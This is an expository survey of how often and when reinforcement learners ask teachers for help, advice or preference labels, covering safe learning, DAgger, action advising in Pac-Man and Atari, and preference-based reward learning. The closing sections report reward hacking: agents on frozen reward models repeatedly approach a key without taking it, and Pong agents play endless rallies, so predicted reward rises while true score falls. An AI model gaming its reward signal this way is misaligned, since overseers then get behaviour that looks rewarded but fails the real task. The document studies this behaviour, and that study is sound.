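*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe, in environments where some actions cannot be undone. In its example, one of two actions leads to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. A learner without help can't know which is which, and trying one to find out may leave it in Hell permanently.

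Some earlier definitions of regret don't capture this failure, because they compare the learner with a reference policy that starts from wherever the learner is. In Hell all actions are equally bad, so a learner there would have no further regret. The 2025 paper instead compares the learner with a teacher that acts separately from the same starting point. If the teacher goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the learner's regret is T − 1.

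The proof reuses the earlier kind of guarantee by counting any drift from the states the teacher would have reached as harm. A drift can lose at most the reward from the rest of the run, so the new regret is at most T + 1 times the expected harm. If that harm tends to zero, the new regret is sublinear. Both regret and requests then grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). The table omits constants and logarithms.

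| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of steps with a request, T = 1,000,000 | How much longer the run must be to halve the share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
| 5 | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4.2 million times |

A camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so the bound is useless for a robot that compares raw images. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They also assume that the learner can measure distances between situations perfectly, and their learner ignores the rewards it receives, so it learns nothing from its own practice. They expect that giving demonstrations before the run, a form of front-loading, could reduce the requests considerably, but they haven't proved that it would.

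If the length of the run is unknown, a standard trick does produce a decreasing schedule. The learner plans for 10,000 steps, then starts again with a plan for 20,000, then 40,000, and so on. With n = 1, the probability of a random request is 10 per cent in the first block, 8.4 per cent in the second and 7.1 per cent in the third. This decrease is much gentler than the linear one in the first section's table, where the last session had a tenth as many requests as the first.

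### Handing over control while labels continue

DAgger, an older method for imitation learning, explicitly uses a decreasing schedule. A learner that copies an expert's recorded behaviour may do well in the states the expert visited, but one mistake can take it to states it has no examples for. If its error rate on the expert's states is ε, its extra loss over T steps can be as high as T²ε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, that is 10, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

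*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) deals with this by letting the learner influence which states the expert labels. In round i, the expert controls each step with probability βᵢ, and the learner controls the rest. The expert then labels every state visited, and the learner trains on all the labels so far. The guarantee requires only that the average of the βᵢ tends to zero. Designers can therefore halve βᵢ each round, a geometric decrease like the one Zhang and colleagues use for their programmed assistant, or set it to zero after the first round.

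The proof gives a stronger guarantee when the expert hands over control quickly. If the expert's control shrinks by a fraction α per round, the extra error after N rounds is at most proportional to (ln T + 1)/(Nα). For T = 100, this is 11/N when control halves each round and 56/N when it shrinks by a tenth each round, so the slower handover needs five times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Ross and colleagues tested this on the video game Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. After 20 rounds, Mario covered an average of 3,030 out of about 4,250 units of distance per stage with halving, and 2,980 with an immediate handover. With a decrease of a tenth per round, he was still improving when the experiment ended. The immediate handover may have done slightly worse because Mario often got stuck in early rounds, which produced many labels for the same spot.

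But only the expert's control decreased. The number of requests stayed constant, with the expert labelling about 5,000 states in every round. In a second experiment, a person taught a program to steer a racing kart. When all the data came from the person's own laps, more laps didn't help, because they were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 labels each. Here later labels on the learner's driving helped more than additional labels on the expert's.

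### Learners that defer less and less

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, reduce the requests themselves. Their learner holds beliefs about how the world works and how the teacher behaves. It takes the most probable world models, enough to cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, and picks the policy with the best worst-case result across them. It then draws one world model and one teacher model at random from its beliefs and uses them to estimate how well the teacher would do. It asks the teacher for help when this estimate exceeds its own worst-case result by more than a random margin.

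Suppose the estimate for the teacher is 0.8, the learner's worst case is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The learner asks the teacher for help when the margin is smaller than the gap between the two values, 0.3, which has a probability of 15 per cent. Once the learner has learned enough to raise its worst case to 0.75, the probability falls to 2.5 per cent. Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as the teacher and that the probability of a request tends to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, though the teacher may be.

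These results need very few assumptions about the environment, but the true world and the teacher's true policy must both be among the models the learner considers. Computing the learner's beliefs is infeasible except in very simple cases. The proof also doesn't establish how fast requests fall. Even if the probability of asking tends to zero, the total number of requests can grow without limit. If the learner asks with probability 1/t at step t, it makes about 14 requests in a million steps and 28 in a trillion. If it asks with probability 1/√t, it makes about 2,000 in a million steps and two million in a trillion.

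*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) applies similar caution to a learner that only imitates. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives 0.6 and 0.4, the learner takes the first action with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1. As the models' probabilities get closer, the learner asks less often.

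Requests can fall much faster under stronger assumptions. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, considers a learner with a finite number of hypotheses about its environment and advisor, and finitely many states and actions. The advisor never takes an action that does permanent damage and has at least a small chance of taking the best one. The learner takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor might take it too, so the action is safe. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor, whose choice helps it rule out hypotheses. This learner approaches the best possible performance even if the advisor rarely achieves it, whereas the learner of Plaut and colleagues aims to match its teacher.

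If H is the number of steps ahead that the learner effectively takes into account, its regret grows at most as H^(3/4), and the total number of delegations over an endless run grows as H^(1/4). Increasing H from 10,000 to 100 million raises H^(1/4) only from 10 to 100. But both growth rates omit a factor that grows faster than the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses multiply these figures by at least 1,000. The total number of delegations stays limited because the learner has a finite list of hypotheses and eventually has nothing more to ask.

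### Paying for each answer

The clearest proof in favour of early requests concerns learners that pay a fee to see their reward. For a bandit problem with fixed payoffs, Krueger and colleagues show that the best strategy is to ask in every round up to some point and then never again. If the learner doesn't ask in one round, it has no new information in the next and less time left to use an answer, so a request that wasn't worth the fee before can't be worth it now.

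The fee makes learning substantially harder. In the worst case, regret including fees grows as n^(2/3) over n rounds, compared with n^(1/2) when the learner sees every reward for free. Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 against 1,000 for a million rounds. One more answer seldom changes which option looks best, so a learner that values requests one at a time will often judge the next one worthless and stop asking too early. Krueger and colleagues' rule estimates how many answers in a row it would take to overturn the current favourite, and compares the total fee for them with the expected loss from committing now.

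The argument for asking first and then never again depends on the learner learning nothing between requests. In an environment with states, it can learn how its actions change its state without making requests, and Krueger and colleagues point out that the best learner sometimes does this before asking about any rewards. They also describe a corridor that ends in a fork. Every route passes through the corridor, so knowing its rewards can't change any decision, and only the two states at the end are worth asking about. A learner that asked at every step until it ran out of requests would use its first ones in the corridor.

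### Bounds for preference labels

When a teacher compares clips, a request doesn't supply an action, and the proofs take a different form. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula. They prove that a learner can get within ε of the best possible return after about

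$$\frac{\kappa\, d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, ignoring logarithms. The factor κ is large when some choices are nearly certain, since such choices reveal little. Halving the permitted shortfall takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes eight times as many. The learner makes one comparison in every round, so this is a bound on the total under a constant schedule.

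A second version of the method saves up pairs of clips and calls the teacher only when the new pairs would multiply the learner's information by a fixed factor, such as two. The number of sessions then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. With ten features and a doubling rule, going from 1,000 rounds to a million adds at most about 100 sessions. The sessions become less frequent but longer, which suits a teacher who dislikes being interrupted.

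The total number of comparisons need not fall in the same way. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a result by Sekhari and colleagues (2023) that, in the worst case, a learner whose regret grows only as √T needs a number of requests proportional to T. So for some problems the request rate can't tend to zero without a loss in performance. Easier problems may need far fewer requests. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, with a programmed teacher, the version that chose the most informative pairs performed best and used far fewer comparisons.

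### New situations set the pace

In the work of Plaut and colleagues, requests triggered by the distance check fall because situations become familiar, and time matters only indirectly. The same rule can therefore produce a steeply decreasing schedule or a constant one. For example, a robot might meet 1,000 distinct situations in a building and ask once in each. If it meets them at random from the start, it makes about 632 requests in the first 1,000 steps, 233 in the next 1,000 and 86 in the third. If its owner instead opens a new part of the building every 1,000 steps, with 100 new situations each time, it makes about 100 requests in every period until it has seen the whole building. The total is the same in both cases.

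The D^n term in the 2024 bound reflects this. If three numbers describe each situation and the range of each number doubles, the allowance for unfamiliar situations becomes eight times as large. A robot that moves to a new warehouse after a year may need as much help as it did on its first day, but it would have few requests left if it had used nearly all of them in the first month.

It is harder for the robot to notice that the right action has changed in a familiar place than to notice that it is in a new place. Plaut and colleagues assume that the teacher's policy stays fixed. If a safety manager lowers the speed limit in an aisle the robot knows well, the distance check finds plenty of similar situations and triggers no request. The robot could learn the new rule only through its random requests, which is a reason to continue some of them after it seems competent.

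The teacher also has to stay available even when requests are rare, because a new situation can come up at any time. Krueger and colleagues note that keeping a person on call is itself costly, but neither their fee nor the other bounds include that cost.

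## Action advice on a fixed budget

The bounds in these proofs are too loose to help a designer with 1,000 pieces of advice to give. Researchers have therefore compared schedules by experiment, fixing the amount of advice and varying when the learner gets it. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) began this line of work, using as teachers reinforcement learners that had already mastered the task. Torrey and Taylor hoped such programs would one day teach people to play computer games, and they limited the advice mainly because human students have only so much patience. Later researchers often had a human teacher in mind but still used programs as the teachers in their experiments.

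### Four rules for giving advice

The teacher watches the learner and can recommend an action n times. The learner always takes the recommended action and updates its Q-values as if it had chosen the action itself. Torrey and Taylor compared early advising, importance advising and two further rules that take account of the learner's intended action:

- **Mistake correcting:** the learner announces its intended action, and the teacher advises only if the state is important and it would choose differently.
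- **Predictive advising:** the teacher follows the same rule but has to guess the intended action, using a classifier that it trains on the learner's previous game.

Most of the experiments use Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects pellets in a maze while four ghosts chase it. After eating a power pellet, the player can briefly eat ghosts. Suppose a ghost is close behind and a power pellet lies to the right. The teacher's Q-values might be 420 for going right, 380 for going up and 20 for turning back. The importance I(s), the gap between the highest and lowest values, is 420 − 20 = 400. In a corridor with no ghost nearby and values of 410 and 380, I(s) = 30. With a threshold of 200, importance advising uses a piece of advice near the ghost but not in the corridor. Mistake correcting also saves the advice near the ghost if the learner already intends to go right.

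But if the learner intends to go up, mistake correcting uses a piece of advice to prevent a loss of only 40. I(s) measures the worst possible mistake, which may not be the one the learner is about to make. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, an extended version of the work, Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014) tried two measures that use all the Q-values, but neither made a significant difference.

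Early advice also has little effect if the learner starts with very high estimates for actions it hasn't tried. Suppose the warehouse cart starts with an estimate of 20 for every action. When a teacher tells it to turn right, the estimate for right falls towards its true value of 8.1, so the cart prefers to turn left next time. Torrey and Taylor gave their learners low initial estimates to avoid this problem.

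### Results in Pac-Man and Mountain Car

Each Pac-Man teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, enough for about half of one well-played game, and the learners trained for 1,000 games. Torrey and Taylor regularly paused training to run at least 30 test games without advice, and averaged each learning curve over at least 30 independent runs. They compared the areas under the curves, which increase with both learning speed and final score.

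Each learner received one of two descriptions of the game. The simple description has 16 features that count objects at various distances from the player, and learners using it reach about 2,600 points a game. The other description was designed more carefully and has only seven features, but learners using it reach about 3,800. A player that moves at random scores about 250.

Early advising greatly helped the 16-feature learners but did not significantly help the 7-feature learners, although the three selective rules did. Torrey and Taylor attribute the difference to the 16-feature learners having a simpler policy to learn. Mistake correcting worked best for the 7-feature learners. For the 16-feature learners, predictive advising worked as well as mistake correcting, even though its guesses were right only 79 per cent of the time.

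The best timing also depended on the learner. The best teachers of 16-feature learners gave most of their advice within the first ten games. When both teacher and learner used seven features, the best settings spread the advice over 20 games for importance advising, 60 for predictive advising and 100 for mistake correcting. Mistake correcting probably took longest because it uses no advice when the learner is already right.

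A teacher's advice can also stop being useful once the learner outperforms the teacher. When 16-feature teachers advised 7-feature learners, they did best by giving their advice quickly, before the learners overtook them. Mistake correcting and predictive advising helped significantly in this case, but importance advising did not.

The selective rules change which states receive advice as well as when, so the comparison does not isolate timing. Torrey and Taylor also tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, while early advising has no threshold to tune. However, the area under the curve includes scores from the beginning of training, which should favour early advising.

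Even the slowest of these rules gave its advice within a hundred games, a tenth of the run, while Taylor and colleagues say that unaided learners need between 400 and 800 games to learn. The experiment therefore compares giving all the advice at once with spreading it over early training, not with a constant schedule.

The Mountain Car experiments showed a similar pattern, with smaller differences. In this task, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The teacher could give 100 pieces of advice, fewer than the roughly 150 steps in one good attempt. Mistake correcting and importance advising had small advantages. Predictive advising did worse than in Pac-Man because its guesses were right only about half the time, compared with a third by chance. Learners that divided positions and speeds into a coarse grid needed about 100 attempts to learn the task, and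 their best teachers finished advising within about the first ten. With a finer grid, learners needed about 300 attempts, and the best teachers finished within about 20.

Taylor and colleagues added alternate advising, a rule that comes closer to a pure test of timing. The teacher gives one piece of advice every m steps, regardless of the state, until the budget runs out. They tested it on a small fight from the strategy game StarCraft, with 50 pieces of advice and 15 runs per rule. With a good teacher, both early and alternate advising helped, and the difference between them was not significant. With a poor teacher that had trained for only 200 games, alternate advising did much worse, while early advising still did well. A modest difference could easily go undetected in 15 runs, so the two rules may still differ when the teacher is good.

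### The teacher's attention

In both Pac-Man and StarCraft, mistake correcting was at least as good as any other rule, but the teacher has to keep watching until it finds enough mistakes. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, therefore counted the states that the teacher had to examine and the number of games before the advice ran out. Their teacher was still a program, but they wanted to know how much attention a person would need to follow the rules. A driver who helps train a semi-autonomous car is in the car anyway, so the number of states matters most. An expert who visits a laboratory to train a robot would prefer a short teaching period.

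The learners used the 7-feature description of Pac-Man and had already played 100 games alone. After 200 games with a teacher that corrected important mistakes, they averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 under the next best rule. Correcting important mistakes required the teacher to examine about 72,400 states. If the learners decided when to ask for advice, the teacher examined at most about 6,400, but the learners improved less. Another rule corrected every mistake from the start, important or not. It used up the advice within ten games and did not do significantly better than letting the learners ask.

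Amir and colleagues then combined the two approaches. The learner calls the teacher when it judges from its own Q-values that the state is important. The teacher then advises only if it also considers the state important and the intended action wrong, and it keeps watching until the learner no longer needs advice. This reduced the number of states examined from about 72,400 to 64,700 and slightly improved scores, but it lengthened the teaching period to 140 games. The paper gives two durations for the rule in which the teacher watches all the time, 90 games and 50 games. The figure of 90 fits a later remark that joint teaching took 50 games longer.

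An expert in a laboratory might therefore prefer to watch everything for 90 games, while the driver might prefer to look up less often over the course of 140 games. Spreading the calls out did not help by itself. When the learner called the teacher at random half the time, it scored worse and the teacher had to examine more states over a longer period.

### Advice for learners with experience

Amir and colleagues also varied how long the learners had practised alone. Learners with 300 games of experience gained less from advice than those with 100, because they had less room to improve. The teacher also found it harder to spot their mistakes. For these learners, joint teaching saved about 92,200 states compared with constant watching, so constant watching must have taken more than 92,200 states. It took 72,400 for the less experienced learners. A teacher who starts late may therefore have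 to watch more states for a smaller improvement.

The result was different when the game changed. Some learners first played 150 games in a version without power pellets, and so gave little weight to the features describing the pellets. When the pellets appeared, these learners did not discover without advice that they could now eat ghosts, and their scores stopped improving. With advice, they improved quickly. The advice came late in training but early in the new version of the game. If the teacher had used up its budget in the old version, it would have had none left when the learners got stuck.

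In the changed game, learners that called the teacher in unfamiliar states also did better than in the unchanged game, because states near power pellets were both new and important. Amir and colleagues expect the importance rule to work less well in tasks where the learner can easily undo a mistake, such as mapping new territory.

### Early and random advice for deep networks

The Pac-Man learners adjusted only a small number of weights. A deep Q-network stores its experience and trains on random samples of it, so advice can affect the network long after the teacher gives it. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) compared early advising with random advising, in which the learner asks with a probability of one half at each step until the budget runs out.

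In one of Ilhan and colleagues' tasks, the learner had to cross a grid with pits within 50 steps and was rewarded only at the goal. With a budget of 5,000 pieces of advice over 100,000 steps, early advising worked well, but random advising was no better than none. The learner needs to follow the teacher for many steps in a row. Suppose a route requires 20 correct moves, and an untrained learner picks at random among four actions whenever it has no advice. If it gets advice half the time, each move has a 62.5 per cent chance of being correct, so it completes the route without a mistake about once in 12,000 attempts. Giving advice for whole attempts, with gaps between them, would avoid this problem, but Ilhan and colleagues did not test such a schedule.

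With 50,000 pieces of advice, early advising failed badly on the same grid. The learner followed the teacher for half of the run and got too little experience of its own choices. For example, a cart that is always told to turn right never tries turning left. If its network wrongly rates left above right, nothing corrects the error, and the cart turns left as soon as the advice stops.

İlhan and colleagues repeated the comparison on five simplified Atari games, with 50,000 pieces of advice in runs of 1.5 million steps. *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021) used full Atari games, with 25,000 pieces of advice in runs of five million steps and three runs per method. The table gives the average final scores.

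| Game | No advice | Early advising | Random advising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix (simplified) | 11.3 | 23.7 | 16.0 |
| Breakout (simplified) | 54.1 | 59.8 | 86.8 |
| Freeway (simplified) | 6.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Seaquest (simplified) | 5.1 | 32.3 | 37.3 |
| Space Invaders (simplified) | 124.5 | 127.5 | 126.7 |
| Enduro | 1,066 | 1,131 | 1,171 |
| Freeway | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Pong | 1.0 | 3.7 | 11.5 |
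| Q\*bert | 3,155 | 2,278 | 2,529 |
| Seaquest | 4,496 | 6,538 | 5,033 |

Neither random nor early advising won consistently. Random advising scored higher in the bat-and-ball games Breakout and Pong. Ilhan and colleagues suggest that much of the advice in Breakout is wasted, since the player often has nothing to do until the ball comes back. Early advising was clearly ahead in Asterix. In Seaquest, random advising led in the simplified version and early advising in the full one, though scores varied widely between runs. In Q\*bert, both rules produced lower scores than no advice at all.

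Random advising lasts only twice as long as early advising, so it also gives all its advice early in training. In the simplified games it ends after about 100,000 of the 1.5 million steps. In the full games it ends after about 50,000 of five million, and the network doesn't start learning until 50,000 steps have been stored. So in the full games neither rule advises a partly trained learner, and the two differ only in how much of the learner's own nearly random behaviour is mixed in with the teacher's actions.

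A larger advice budget sometimes lowered the score. When Ilhan and colleagues increased the budget in the simplified games from 50,000 to 250,000, the final score in Freeway fell from 9.2 to 7.5 with early advising but stayed about the same with random advising. Averaged over the five games, random advising scored 6 per cent higher than early advising with the small budget and 16 per cent higher with the large one. A designer with a large budget therefore has more reason to spread the advice out.

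They also tested a teacher on the grid who became available only after 25,000 steps, when the learner had already settled on a poor policy. Learners designed to ask in new or uncertain states didn't benefit, because by then they had seen the states often and their estimates had settled. Another version judged how new a state was by comparing it only with states where it had already received advice. That learner did ask, and it learned from the teacher with both budgets. Late advice could still work, but only if the learner's own practice didn't stop it from asking.

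Importance advising can also fail when the teacher's Q-values are unreliable. İlhan and colleagues (2019) trained teams of three programs to cover three landmarks on a grid, and each program could advise the others. When a beginner joined two more experienced programs, importance advising did slightly better than early advising. When each program had trained on a different part of the grid, early advising did better. The area under its best learning curve was 112.7, compared with 107.6 for importance advising and 105.5 without advice. Each program may have misjudged the importance of states outside the part where it had trained.

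### Reusing early advice

A learner can ask for advice early and still use it later. İlhan and colleagues gave each learner 10,000 pieces of advice at the start of a run of three million steps, and a separate network then learned to imitate the teacher. In about half of the later episodes, the learner replaced random exploratory actions with the actions this network recommended, but only in states that resembled those in which it had received advice. To check the resemblance, the software ran the network 100 times with random parts switched off and measured how much its recommendations varied.

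In Pong, learners without advice finished with an average score of −2.8. Early advising raised this to 6.7, and early advising with reuse raised it to 13.4. The learner reused advice about 73,000 times, or about seven times for each piece the teacher gave. This imitated advice matched what the teacher would have said only 68 per cent of the time. In the racing game Enduro, it matched 54 per cent of the time. The learner still improved faster with reuse than without it, but the final scores were about the same.

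In *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation*, İlhan and colleagues let learners keep reusing advice well beyond the first 500,000 steps. The share of episodes with reuse fell from a half to a tenth between steps 500,000 and two million. Extending reuse raised the final score in Q\*bert from 2,359 to 3,764, above the 3,155 of learners without advice, but made little difference in the other four games.

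They also had the learner ask for advice only when the imitating network was uncertain, instead of at every step until the budget ran out. This improved the final scores by less than 8 per cent in every game. If a learner can store advice and generalise from it, the exact timing of its requests may matter less. A decreasing schedule of reuse also requires no further work from the teacher, unlike a decreasing schedule of requests. But the imitating network can only repeat what the teacher has already shown it, so it would not have helped the Pac-Man learners that met power pellets for the first time.

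### Teachers that learn when to advise

Early and importance advising both rely on a designer's idea of when advice is useful. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas, 2017) instead treats the choice between advising and staying silent as a reinforcement learning problem for the teacher. In its method, Q-Teaching, the teacher's reward for advising is the difference between the Q-values of its own action and the learner's intended action, and its reward for staying silent is zero.

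Near the ghost in the earlier example, advising a learner that intends to go up gives the teacher a reward of 420 − 380 = 40. If the learner doesn't announce its action, the teacher assumes the worst one and receives 400, which is I(s). A teaching session covers many games and ends when the advice runs out or the learner is expected to have stopped changing. The teacher therefore has a reason to save advice if it has learned that larger gaps are likely later. An earlier method by Zimmer and colleagues also gives the teacher the remaining budget and the number of games the learner has played, so it can learn a schedule directly.

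A programmed teacher can find a good schedule by practising on one new learner after another. A person could hardly do this, since each practice session requires an untrained learner. A person might use the program's schedule, but only if the program is a good model of how that person teaches.

Fachantidis and colleagues also found that the best player was not the best teacher. They let six Pac-Man programs give 1,000 pieces of advice, one every four steps. The weakest player averaged 2,493 points when playing alone, compared with 3,634 for the best player, but it improved every kind of learner and taught almost as well as the best teacher. Programs whose scores varied less from game to game, relative to their average, tended to teach better.

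Their explanation applies especially to early advice. A teacher's Q-values measure the reward the learner can expect if it follows the teacher's policy afterwards, which a beginner is unlikely to do. Suppose the packing table in the warehouse is worth only 3. Turning right at the junction is then worth 0.9² × 3 = 2.43 to a cart that keeps going straight, and turning left is worth 1. If a beginner has only a one-half probability of going straight at each of the next two squares, and otherwise gets nothing, it can expect only 0.61 from turning right. Advice to turn right, given only at the junction, would therefore lower its expected reward on that trip. Advice at all three squares would let it reach the table. Early advice may therefore work best in unbroken sequences, as it did on the grid with pits.

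### Newer programmed and language-model advisers

Recent experiments often fix the rate of advice and study something else. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), each teacher has a set probability of being available and another of giving correct advice, and its wrong answers are always the worst possible action. The adviser in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (2026) has a fixed advice frequency of 0.5 and is right either 100% or 90% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the frequency of human advice varies from task to task. People are also unlikely to make mistakes at the same rate in easy and difficult states, and their attention may fade over a long session.

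Other methods are designed to get more out of each answer. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner asks an expert about the state where it is most uncertain. The expert can attach a general condition to the recommended actions, so one answer applies to many states.

Language models now also act as teachers. *When and What to Teach* (2026) considers a program that works through a fixed sequence of tasks on websites. The program tries each task alone. If it fails, the system decides whether to use part of its budget on a demonstration from a stronger model. A successful demonstration and the failed attempt form a pair from which the program can learn. The aim is to succeed at as many tasks as possible on the first attempt, which favours early demonstrations. But the system cannot request help with a kind of failure before it happens, and if it requests help after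 every early failure, it may have too little budget left for new kinds of task.

In *AdviSD* (2026), an adviser learns when to advise a language model. The language model itself does not learn, and it does not keep the advice in its permanent history. Early advice can therefore affect the rest of a task, but it does not make the model better at the next one.

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner with a strict budget for calls to a language model. Before each call, the learner predicts the model's likely answer. It follows the advice only if a cautious estimate of the advised action's value is no more than a small tolerance below the highest optimistic estimate for any action. For example, if the cautious estimate is 5.0, the highest optimistic estimate is 5.3 and the tolerance is 0.5, the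 learner may take the advised action because the gap is only 0.3.

The learner can also reuse stored answers until a detector signals that the environment has changed. To pass the paper's test, this feature must do better than both storing no answers and discarding them after a fixed time, in trials that reserve part of the budget for requests after the change.

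## Constant and decreasing schedules for labels

Most learners that received action advice also had rewards from the environment, but a learner that depends on preference labels or ratings has only its reward model, and nothing corrects that model once the labels stop. A label can also have a wider effect than a piece of advice, because many methods rescore all of the learner's stored experience whenever they refit the reward model. A label from late in training can therefore change the rewards for the learner's first attempts.

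### A decreasing label rate in games and simulated robots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained learners on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the true reward. They used a decreasing schedule for both. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the labels compared clips of an untrained policy. After that, the labelling rate at frame T, as a fraction of its initial level, was

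$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

With a budget of 700 labels, the teacher therefore gave 175 before training began. The rate fell to half its initial value after two million frames and to a third after four million. On Atari, the teacher gave 500 of the 5,500 labels before training, the constant in the formula was five million, and the rate stepped down every five million frames.

Christiano and colleagues say this schedule roughly halves the label rate each time the elapsed time doubles, which is accurate only late in a run. On Atari, the formula lowers the rate by a third between 5 million and 10 million frames, and by almost half between 50 million and 100 million.

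The schedule was a compromise between making the reward model good enough at the start for the learner to make progress and letting it adapt as the learner reached new states. On Atari, the team also trained the reward model for 200 passes before the learner began, because a learner that practised on an untrained reward model might pick up a bad policy and never recover.

On Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the software had dropped the first 2,500, including every label on the untrained policy. Those early labels helped the learner get started but had no direct effect on the final reward model.

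Human labels followed the schedule only approximately, because the contractors worked at uneven rates. In many games, the learner did only about as well with human labels as with 40 per cent fewer labels from a programmed teacher. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because labelling in bursts concentrates the labels on a narrow range of behaviour. On Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, they blame the learner's irregular progress on one contractor who departed from the usual schedule. This is weak evidence that timing matters, since each task had only one run with human labels.

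### All the labels at the start

The same team also tested the most extreme form of front-loading, in which a programmed teacher gave every label at the beginning. On the robotics tasks, this schedule and the decreasing one each used 700 labels, with five runs per task. On Atari, the all-at-once schedule used 5,000 labels and the decreasing one 5,500, with three runs per game.

The learners that received only early labels did poorly. In Pong, some of them learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. This is probably because an untrained player keeps missing the ball and hardly ever wins a point, so labels on its clips can teach a reward model that missing is bad but little about scoring. A player who returns the ball forever then gets a high reward from that model. A teacher who was still giving labels could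 have compared one of these rallies with a clip of a winning shot.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that feedback generally has to continue alongside training. Their experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that a decreasing schedule is better than a constant one, because they didn't test a constant one.

The problem may lie in which clips the teacher judged as well as when the teacher judged them. In some of the experiments in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, a teacher rated a fixed set of clips before a new learner began to train. The clips came from the whole training history of another learner, so they showed poor, middling and skilled behaviour. New learners could make progress with the resulting reward models, even when the ratings came from people. However, in Reacher, where a robot arm has to touch a target, learners trained on reward models from human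 ratings finished with an average return of −27.7, while the clips that people had rated averaged −13.3. This approach also requires a fairly competent learner before training starts, which a designer with a new task usually doesn't have.

### Larger and smaller budgets on Atari

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used almost the same decreasing rate for nine games. Its full schedule had 500 labels at the start and another 6,300 over 50 million steps. If the rate followed the formula exactly, about 2,890 of the later labels came in the first 10 million steps and 530 in the last 10 million. A constant schedule would have had 1,260 in each.

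When people did the labeling, they labeled a batch about every six hours, so a run lasted more than ten days. At the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour, the full budget took about nine hours of work. By the formula, the first batch after training began would have taken about 45 minutes and the last less than five.

Ibarz and colleagues compared the full schedule with versions that had a half, a quarter and a sixth as many labels (3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 in total). All four schedules had the same shape, so they differed in the amount of feedback but not its timing. The table gives approximate scores for learners that learned only from a programmed teacher's labels.

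| Game | 3,400 labels | 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,000 |

Doubling the label budget raised the score in three games, lowered it in two and made no difference in one. Given such irregular results, this experiment, with three runs per condition, could easily have missed a modest effect of timing.

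Another kind of early help, starting the learner from a policy based on an expert's recorded games, had a much clearer effect in other runs. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring, learners made no progress from labels alone but did with these demonstrations. In Q\*bert, learners with demonstrations and the smallest label budget beat learners with the largest budget and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. A designer who wants more human effort at the start can therefore use demonstrations and still spread the labels over the run.

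### New learners on frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from the best run for each game, froze it, and trained a new learner on it from scratch. Although the new learner had a good reward model from the first step, it did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the learner found behaviour that the reward model scored highly but that earned few real points. As training went on, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed.

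One cause is that the reward models were less accurate over short stretches of play than over long ones. If a reward model starts giving reward just before a player picks up a key, the player may collect more reward by repeatedly approaching the key and backing away than by taking it. When the teacher kept labeling during training, the true score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially if some labels were wrong. But a learner that exploits a loophole produces clips of the exploit, which the teacher can then mark down. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen.

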